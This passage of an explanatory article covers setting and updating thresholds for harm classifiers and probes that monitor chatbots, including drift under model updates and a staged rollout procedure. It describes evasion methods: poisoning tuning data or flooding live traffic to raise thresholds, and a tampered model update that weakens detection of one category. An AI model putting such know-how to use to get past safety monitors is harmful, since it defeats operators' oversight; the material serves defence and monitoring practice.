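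A second classifier avoids that spiral, but its errors still bias the threshold. Attacks it misses stay in the sample and push the threshold up. If it removes 90% of the 10,000 attacks, 1,000 remain, and the 800 or so that score above the old threshold use up four-fifths of the budget. Benign messages it wrongly removes push the threshold down, especially if both classifiers make the same mistakes.

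Human review gives a cleaner estimate, and the workload is moderate because only the highest-scoring exchanges affect the threshold. During the surge, reviewers could read one in 20 of the 20,000 highest-scoring exchanges, or 1,000. The operator would then lower the threshold until 50 of the exchanges the reviewers judged benign scored above it. Those 50 represent about 1,000 benign exchanges in the full traffic, with a standard error of about 14%.

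An operator can also keep a stored set of benign messages. An attack surge cannot affect this set, but it will gradually stop resembling current traffic. Reweighting the old messages to match new ones is difficult. Leong tried to calculate the weights using a model trained to distinguish old messages from new ones. For three of four classifiers, the model separated them perfectly, which pushed every weight to its lower limit and made the reweighting useless. Compressing the messages' internal representations to 32 dimensions beforehand helped on the one type of shift that Leong retested.

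Attackers who can influence the tuning data may also be able to shift the threshold. On the service with a daily reset, someone could send 1,000 blatantly harmful messages on Monday to raise Tuesday's threshold, then send the real request on Tuesday. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested a similar attack on a stored benign set of 1,000 prompts. They replaced 1% of the set with harmful prompts that scored very high, then reset the threshold to flag 1% of the set. The ten planted prompts accounted for the entire 1%, and the classifier afterwards flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. When they used unlabelled live traffic as the reference, poisoning 2% of it had much the same effect.

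An attacker needs access to a stored tuning set to poison it, but anyone with an account can add messages to one drawn from live traffic. Operators can limit how many messages each account contributes to the tuning set and have a person approve any reset that would raise the threshold by more than a small amount.

### New versions of the classifier or the chatbot

Shire and Kim also provide the most direct evidence on how model updates affect thresholds. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts from a language model's activations, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and then replaced the model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold. Across 18 tests on 16 public updates, the FPR at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

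AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of these tests. If an update raises every prompt's score by the same amount, their ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but more benign prompts cross the threshold. If benign scores are normally distributed, an increase of 1.3 standard deviations raises the FPR from 1% to 15%.

An operator can detect such a change by rescoring the stored benign prompts with the new model. Shire and Kim estimated the new FPR from the mean and standard deviation of those scores. Across probes from many layers of the first nine model and dataset combinations, this check caught 91.8% of the cases in which the FPR had doubled or halved, and cleared 89.8% of the others. A check based on AUROC caught only 1.9% of those doubled or halved cases. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test caught more of them than the FPR estimate did, but cleared only 54.3% of the others. Resetting the threshold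 on benign prompts brought the average FPR back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target.

Eight of the ten large increases came from the first nine tests. The later tests used different kinds of update and a different prompt format, so the results don't show which updates are riskiest. The results also apply only to probes, because a guard model with its own fixed weights gives the same text the same score even after the chatbot changes.

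Switching to a different classifier can require a very different threshold. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, published in October 2026, compared six models on the same task. Their study concerns an assistant's gate, not a harm classifier. The gate decides at each pause in a conversation whether to offer the user a short hint, and a false alarm is an unnecessary interruption. The threshold that produced a 2% false-alarm rate varied more than threefold:

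| Model | Threshold at a 2% false-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270M) | 0.205 | 55% |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 0.355 | 66% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.640 | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.680 | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 0.710 | 70% |
| SmolLM2 (360M) | 0.725 | 69% |

In the worst case, running a model at another model's threshold lowered its F1 by 28 points. Successive versions of one classifier may differ less than these six models do, but the models' headline scores did not predict the size or direction of the change. The same reasoning applies to harm classifiers, because their thresholds also depend on each model's score distribution.

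With a hosted service, the operator may not know when the model changes. OpenAI warns in its moderation guide that policies built on its category scores may need recalibration. In the guide's example, both the request and the response name the model as "omni-moderation-latest", without a version number. An operator can detect an upgrade by sending the same few hundred test messages every day and comparing the new scores with the stored ones.

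### An update procedure

An update starts with a fixed holdout, a set of labelled messages that the operator never uses for training or for setting thresholds. Because the messages stay the same, any difference in results comes from the new version. The holdout needs harmful examples from every important category. In one of Shire and Kim's experiments, an attacker who controlled the model update reduced detection of one targeted category in three of five runs. Tests on labelled harmful prompts from each category revealed the drop, but the AUROC check and the FPR estimate did not. The operator sets the new threshold on a separate, recent sample of benign traffic, and adds newer messages to the holdout in dated batches so that earlier comparisons remain possible.

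Operators can also test an updating rule on timestamped messages by setting a threshold on one month's data and applying it to the next month's. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from February to December 2023 for such tests. Its attacks are old, and jailbreaks make up about 17% of the data, so it is more useful for comparing updating rules than for choosing a threshold.

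Next, the new version runs in shadow mode while the old one still makes the decisions. Reviewers need to read only the messages on which the two versions disagree. Suppose the old version alone flags 280 messages, five of them harmful, and the new version alone flags 300, 12 of them harmful. The new version catches seven more harmful messages and wrongly flags 13 more benign ones. These differences are exact even though nobody knows how many harmful messages both versions missed. A shadow run can't show how attackers will respond once the new version starts blocking them.

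The operator then releases the new version in stages, perhaps to 1% of accounts, then 10%, then all of them. On the example service, the first stage produces about ten flags a day, enough to reveal a tenfold increase in false flags but not a doubling. The second stage produces about 100 a day, enough to reveal a doubling.

Before the release, the operator decides what would trigger a rollback, such as a doubling of the flag rate together with a fall in precision. A rise in the flag rate alone could come from an attack, and rolling back a stricter version during one would help the attacker. A rollback has to restore the old threshold, classifier and score calculation together. If the operator updated a chatbot that a probe monitors, the rollback has to restore the old chatbot too. Customers of a hosted service usually can't bring back the old model, so they have to fall back on a new threshold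 or a second classifier.

Each update needs a dated record of the classifier and chatbot versions, the score formula, the threshold, the tuning data, the measured error rates and the reason for the change. Without the dates, an operator who sees false flags rise in March can't tell whether a change in the users or in the software caused it.
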